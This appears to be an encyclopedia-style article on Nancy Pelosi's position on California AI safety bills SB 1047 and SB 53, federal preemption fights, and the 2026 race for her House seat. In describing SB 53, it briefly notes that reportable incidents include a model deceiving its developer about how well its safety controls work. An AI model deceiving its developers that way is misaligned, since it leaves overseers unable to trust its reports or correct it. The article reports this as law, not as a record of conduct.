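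Pelosi closed by asking for California legislation that would be "a model for the nation", which Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) also reported. She wanted it to help small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big technology companies, dominate, but she did not say what a better bill would contain. Wiener could claim to have tried to do this, since his bill exempted small companies through a cost threshold and included a plan for public computing power. Lofgren and Eshoo thought the bill would have the opposite effect, because the few companies that had to comply would gain influence over the regulators.

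In her statement, Pelosi did not name any clause of SB 1047 that she wanted to change. Wiener could have made the same complaint about it that he made about OpenAI's letter against the bill on 21 August, when he wrote in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision". Lofgren, by contrast, had raised objections that he could refute or address by amending the bill.

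The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists Rivas among the 48. The amendments had evidently not satisfied Pelosi, who repeated her criticism on KQED's radio programme Forum on 29 August, calling the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed".

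### Explanations for her stance

The simplest explanation is that she thought it was a bad bill. She held that view before and after the amendments, and on Forum she said that California, as the birthplace of AI, had a responsibility not to pass a bill that "does not do the job". She had protected California's privacy law, so she was not hostile to regulation in general. But because she never discussed the bill's provisions, it is hard to tell how closely she had studied them or whether any amendment would have changed her mind.

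Her own words suggest that she relied heavily on Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Only nine of the California delegation's 40 Democrats, including Pelosi, had publicly opposed the bill by then. Lieu, whom she named as a leader of the House's work on AI, had not signed the letter. She had followed Sacramento Democrats on the ADPPA, but most of them supported SB 1047, and this time she sided with the House members who represented Silicon Valley. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener's, had also asked for more work on the bill.

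A more suspicious explanation is that donors influenced Pelosi's position. She was still raising money for House Democrats in an election year, and some of the bill's opponents were rich. Technology firms were also long-standing donors to her, but federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so counts of such donations combine gifts from companies' political committees and their employees. These counts don't show what a donor asked for or thought of a particular bill.

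The industry was also divided. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, Anthropic concluded in late August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and OpenAI announced its opposition only after Pelosi announced hers. The closest she came to an answer was saying that she wanted to favour small companies over large ones. Her position was useful to the bill's opponents. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) cited it while asking for a veto, which shows how the industry used her statement but not why she made it.

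Her household also had money at stake. Members of the House must disclose their spouses' trades in broad ranges of value. Pelosi's reports show that her husband, Paul, an investor, bought options on Nvidia shares in November 2023, then 10,000 shares in June 2024 and another 10,000 on 26 July, three weeks before her statement. Each purchase was worth between $1 million and $5 million. On 26 July he also sold 5,000 Microsoft shares. The household's annual disclosures listed stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which would probably have had to comply with the bill.

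Pelosi's office has long said that she owns no stocks herself and has no part in her husband's trades. She still had a conflict of interest, because she would benefit from the household's gains, but it was not specific to this bill. The family had held large technology stocks for years, and almost any important technology bill would have affected them. Nvidia made chips and was not an obvious target of SB 1047, which set no limit on how much computing power a developer could use. The disclosures establish that she had a financial interest, but not that it influenced her.

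The last explanation concerned her seat. Wiener had opened a committee in 2023 to explore running for it whenever she left, and Politico reported that he might then face her daughter Christine, a Democratic activist. Pelosi could have weakened a possible rival to her daughter, and pleased donors her daughter would need, by opposing his best-known bill. She rejected this on Forum. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, and added that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

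On the available evidence, Pelosi most likely adopted a judgment that colleagues and an academic she trusted had already made. Eight other members of Congress had reached the same conclusion before her, and none of them had a daughter who might run against Wiener. Her opposition therefore needs no family motive to explain it, though one could have made her readier to speak out. Christine Pelosi did not run for the House seat in the end, but that does not show what her mother expected in 2024. A denial would not rule out a family motive either, since a politician who had one would also deny it. Money and the succession may have made it easier for Pelosi to oppose the bill, but nobody has shown that they did.

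### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made a main objection that Pelosi had not raised, that cost and computing power were the wrong basis for the bill's threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules that took account of where and how people used a system.

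Newsom shared Pelosi's worry about innovation, and he too called the bill "well-intentioned", a common courtesy among politicians. But his wording was closer to that of Lofgren, who had told Wiener in August that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used exactly those words to describe the federal government's work on AI guidance. His staff may well have drawn on the delegation's letters, though he could also have picked up the phrase from other opponents of the bill.

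Newsom disagreed with Lofgren and Eshoo about the role of the states, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren praised the veto the same day but repeated that the issue "should be handled at the federal level", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Pelosi had asked for a California law that could be a national model, which left her room to agree with the governor.

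When Newsom announced the veto, he also said that Li and other experts would help the state develop safeguards. Their report became the basis of SB 53, according to Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025). Pelosi had recommended Li by name six weeks before the veto. This is the most suggestive link between her statement and Newsom's actions, but it is weak because Li was among the best-known AI researchers in the state and had made her own case against the bill in a national magazine.

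None of this shows that Pelosi changed Newsom's mind. He did not mention her in his veto message, and he had also heard from Google, OpenAI, investors, the mayor of San Francisco and eight other members of Congress. Most Democratic state legislators had voted for the bill, and her opposition probably made the veto easier to defend within the party.

Wiener said after the veto that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and he partly blamed paralysis in Congress. *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, by Chris MacKenzie, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, had written to Pelosi and her colleagues who had opposed Wiener. The group asked them to pass in Congress the parts of SB 1047 that the signers had said they liked, starting with protection for whistleblowers.

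## After the veto: federal limits on state AI laws and the contest for her seat

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another AI safety bill by Wiener, SB 53. Two months later Pelosi signed a letter that praised the new law and opposed federal attempts to block laws like it. In 2026, however, she campaigned for Wiener's opponent in the race to succeed her.

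### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 drew on the work of the experts Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. Fei-Fei Li, whom Pelosi had cited against SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. In their final report, published on 17 June 2025, they recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, under which companies could keep developing new models but would have to be open about the risks. They also wrote that evidence that AI contributes to weapons risks and to concerns about losing control of it had grown since their March draft.

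Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing power. In July he added disclosure rules based on the report, his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The group did not endorse any particular bill, so Li's work on the report does not show that she supported SB 53.

SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they are addressing the risk of catastrophe, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent one. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, leaving out trade secrets, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents include a model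 deceiving its developer about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for a public computing cluster.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own published protocol. But the law creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Scott Wiener's office. It also leaves out SB 1047's requirements for an off-switch and yearly outside audits, and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

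*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. A company could satisfy much of the law by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it. But the lighter duties also addressed the best objections to SB 1047. Developers of open models no longer had to fear lawsuits under SB 53 over what strangers did with their models, and courts would not have to decide whether a company's safety tests were good enough. Pelosi had asked in 2024 for a California law that could be a model for the nation, and SB 53 came closer than SB 1047 to what her allies had wanted.

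### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. In California, it would have made more than 20 laws from the previous year unenforceable and threatened 30 pending bills, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). One of those bills would have required insurers to report when they used AI to deny health care.

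The House passed the tax bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Pelosi voted no, as did every other Democrat who voted. Democrats had many reasons to oppose the bill, above all its cuts to health coverage, so her vote is weak evidence of her views on AI.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates how many of them objected to the idea, since Cruz himself voted for removal after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned the shorter moratorium they had been negotiating.

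Supporters of federal limits on state AI laws tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump's administration was also drafting an executive order against those laws. The draft called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

### The letter Pelosi signed

On 26 November, 81 House Democrats wrote to House and Senate leaders to oppose both plans. Doris Matsui of Sacramento, who had fought for California's privacy law in 2022, was the first to sign. The signers argued that states should remain "laboratories of democracy", especially when the federal government had yet to enact, "or even seriously discuss", a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. They called SB 53 a "common-sense framework" that protected the public without overburdening smaller developers.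 In the letter, which Matsui's office (2025) published, they also noted that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it.

Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Ami Bera signed the letter, which praised SB 53. Khanna and Bera had both asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Lofgren, whose judgment Pelosi had relied on in 2024, had made the same request, as had Nanette Barragán, Lou Correa and Scott Peters. All four were still in the House but did not sign. Members skip group letters for many reasons, so their absence does not mean that they favoured a moratorium.

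A signature on such a letter is weaker evidence of Pelosi's views than a statement in her own name, like her opposition to SB 1047. One office usually drafts the letter and collects the names, and most signers don't help write it. Opposing Trump also carried little political risk for a Democrat. The letter was mainly about federal interference, and SB 53 took up only part of one paragraph.

The signature is better evidence of her view on preemption than of her view on SB 53, because it fits her own earlier statements. In 2022 she defended California's freedom to go further than the federal privacy bill, the ADPPA, and when she opposed SB 1047 she did not argue that states should leave AI to the federal government. She was at least willing to put her name to praise for SB 53, which is consistent with opposing SB 1047 because the two measures place very different duties on developers.

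Her view of Congress seems to have changed more. In August 2024 she pointed to work under way in both chambers and the Biden administration. Fifteen months later she joined colleagues in complaining that the federal government had barely begun. By then Republicans held the White House and both chambers, and a federal rule was more likely to weaken state laws than to strengthen them.

Congress passed the defence bill without the moratorium. Trump signed his order on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to use federal grants to pressure states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Matsui then introduced a bill to cancel the order (Quiver's *Matsui and Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump Administration's AI Moratorium*). In March, House Republican leaders promised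 to act on a national AI framework the administration had just released (House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026)).

### Little from Pelosi since

Pelosi does not appear to have made any public statement of her own on AI regulation since she signed the letter. She gave interviews and speeches throughout the 2026 campaign and could have mentioned the subject in passing, but she is not known to have issued anything like her 2024 press release.

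Pelosi had an obvious occasion to speak about AI when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly quit on 8 September 2026 and set off widespread alarm about AI companies "gambling with our lives". Voters in her district began asking canvassers harder questions about AI, according to *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026). Both candidates for her seat had to answer those questions, but Pelosi was retiring and had less need to.

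Her voting record does not supply the missing information, because the House held few votes on rules for AI developers. In July 2026 Ted Lieu said he could not name one law with AI guardrails that Republican leaders had passed that term (Ted Lieu's office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026)). He overlooked the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. But that law does not regulate how companies build or test models, and the House passed it by 409 to 2, so a vote for it would not distinguish her from most other members.

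Her office also did not respond when a NOTUS reporter asked about her record on technology for *The Race to Replace Nancy Pelosi Could Be All About Tech Regulation*. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told NOTUS that she had pursued "as light a touch of regulation as possible" to satisfy her constituents while letting colleagues call for more. His description fits the stalled antitrust bill better than it fits her defence of California's privacy law.

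### The contest for her seat

Wiener announced his candidacy in October 2025, before Pelosi announced her retirement on 6 November. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former congressional aide who was already running, put $5 million he had made in the technology industry into his campaign. Connie Chan, a city supervisor who chaired the board's budget committee, had strong support from labour unions and Chinese American voters.

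Pelosi praised Chan for weeks and attended her fundraisers before endorsing her on 18 May 2026, two weeks before the primary. California's top two primary finishers advance to the November election, regardless of party. Polls showed Wiener well ahead, with Chan and Chakrabarti in a close race for second. Voters had returned only about 5 percent of their ballots, according to Axios' *Nancy Pelosi backs Connie Chan in high-stakes congressional race*, so the endorsement could still affect the result.

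On 2 June Wiener came first and Chan second. Barmann (2026) recalled the next day, in *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot*, that Pelosi had predicted Chan would do better than people expected. Pelosi's endorsement probably helped, but Chan had been level with Chakrabarti without it and might have come second anyway.

It was less useful against Wiener. The state Democratic Party and the San Francisco Chronicle backed him, while Senator Adam Schiff and several current and former California members of Congress joined Pelosi in supporting Chan. Newsom had said he would endorse someone but had not done so by election day. Barmann (2026), in *Newsom, Possibly Afraid of Pelosi's Wrath, Declines to Endorse*, guessed that the governor was deferring to Pelosi but did not want to offend Wiener.

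A University of Southern California poll of 454 likely voters in mid-October put Wiener ahead of Chan by 47 percent to 41, within the margin of error. It also found that 55 percent approved of Pelosi and 32 percent did not. Christian Grose, the political scientist who ran the poll, said her usual supporters were split, with a slight majority for Wiener, while Chan drew heavily on voters further to the left. The New York Post's *'The Godmother's' power fades* quotes him as saying that Chan "might be losing by a lot without the endorsement" from Pelosi. Much of the left preferred Chan, although Pelosi had first won the seat in 1987 by beating the candidate of the Democratic left.

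*Speaker emerita, speaking* (David and Zhou, 2026) reports that Pelosi kept campaigning for Chan in late October, making several more appearances and phoning some voters herself. Wiener won on 3 November. Chan conceded the next day, saying she no longer saw a path to victory, according to *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (Lopez, 2026). Later reports called the race tight. California does not certify its final count until mid-December.

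### AI policy and AI money in the campaign

In a televised debate on 1 October, both candidates rejected Trump's suggestion that AI companies could regulate themselves (CalMatters, *Would-be Pelosi successors debate who's more progressive in San Francisco congressional race*, 2026). They agreed that Washington needed to act but disagreed about how it should, according to KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026).

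Wiener campaigned on the laws he had already written. Chan's main criticism was that he might not be independent of the companies he proposed to regulate. Zhou (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* that Chan pressed him at another debate in October on the millions of dollars an AI-backed group had put toward supporting him.

The group was Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. It provided more than $3 million, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarises an interview Wiener gave to MIT Technology Review. The article says the money went to his campaign, but federal law does not allow a group to give a candidate nearly that much, so most or all of it must have been the group's own spending on his behalf.

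Wiener replied that Public First Action was backing him for his record, because he was the first American lawmaker to get an AI law passed. The timing supports him, since he wrote SB 1047 long before the group spent anything on his race, and Anthropic had asked him to weaken that bill. But Chan's concern was partly about the future, and Wiener's record doesn't show whether he would resist a company whose money had helped elect him.

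Advocates of AI regulation had expected to face far more money from their opponents. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future, a political committee friendly to the AI industry, had pledged $100 million for the 2026 elections. But in Pelosi's district, the largest known sum from an AI-backed group went to support the legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law.

### Why she backed Chan

Pelosi said she was judging who would do the job best. "I know this district, I know the Congress, and I know Connie," she said in the endorsement video, as Miller (2026) reported for CalMatters. She cited Chan's work on the city budget, her experience as an Asian American immigrant and her commitment to the social safety net. She also praised Chan as "a mom who knows her power". Wiener, who had once called Pelosi his hero, praised her in response and said the winner would have "giant stilettos to fill".

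Others looked for personal motives. Mark Barabak, a Los Angeles Times columnist, suggested Pelosi might resent Wiener for entering the race before she had announced her retirement, or for blocking her daughter Christine's path to the seat. He also mentioned her long record of promoting women in politics. Newsroom America's *L.A. Times Examines Pelosi's Role in Fight to Succeed Her in Congress* (2026) summarises his column, which quotes Eric Jaye, a veteran San Francisco strategist. Jaye thought Pelosi, the daughter of a machine politician, simply "wanted to be able to make that choice" herself.

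Axios added that she seemed to be opposing the party's anti-establishment wing. That would explain why she wanted to stop Chakrabarti in the primary, but not why she preferred Chan to Wiener, who had the party's endorsement.

There was also a rumour that Chan would only hold the seat until Christine Pelosi was ready to run for it. In September, Christine called this "a cockamamie thing" and promised not to run against Chan "ever" (Zhou, 2026, *Christine Pelosi vows not to 'ever' run against Connie Chan, quashing rumors*). She was running instead for Wiener's state senate seat, either in 2028 or sooner if he left for Congress. A Wiener victory would let her run sooner, so her mother's campaign against him did not obviously help Christine. Even so, Pelosi may have been angry with him on her daughter's behalf.

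Neither Miller nor Axios connected the endorsement to SB 1047, and the summary of Barabak's column does not list the bill among Pelosi's motives. NOTUS discussed her opposition to the bill alongside the race for her seat, but it did so months before she endorsed anyone and did not suggest that one would affect the other. A dispute over AI would also be an odd reason to choose Chan, who wanted to regulate the industry too. The endorsement shows that Pelosi was willing to work hard against Wiener by 2026, but it is poor evidence of her motives in 2024, because he had since given her a new reason to resent him by entering the race before she was ready to leave.

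### What Wiener wants Congress to do

Wiener will join a new Democratic majority in the House in January 2027. Hours after news organisations declared him the winner, he told MIT Technology Review that he wanted a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats formed one. According to Newsroom America's summary, he also proposed a strong federal regulator, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory testing and audits, and a way to shut models down. The audits and the shutdown provision revived parts of SB 1047. For the regulator, he pointed to legislation by Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047. He also opposed broad federal preemption, arguing, like the signers of the 2025 letter, that states serve as laboratories.

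By December he was proposing limits he had not put in either state bill. At an Axios event on 3 December he called for "very strong action" on AI in the first 100 days of the new Congress. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He wanted to block it until strong safeguards existed, and perhaps permanently, according to Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. He also wanted Congress to cap the computing power companies use to research, develop and train models, and to steer computing towards consumer products and safety research. These limits would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

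Wiener will have little power to achieve this alone. Pho (2026) noted in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that his experience in California does not guarantee him much influence as a first-term member of Congress. Wiener called himself "cautiously optimistic" but acknowledged that Congress had a poor record on technology and that Trump might block a bill. Trump had dismissed warnings of catastrophic AI risk as a "hoax", and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
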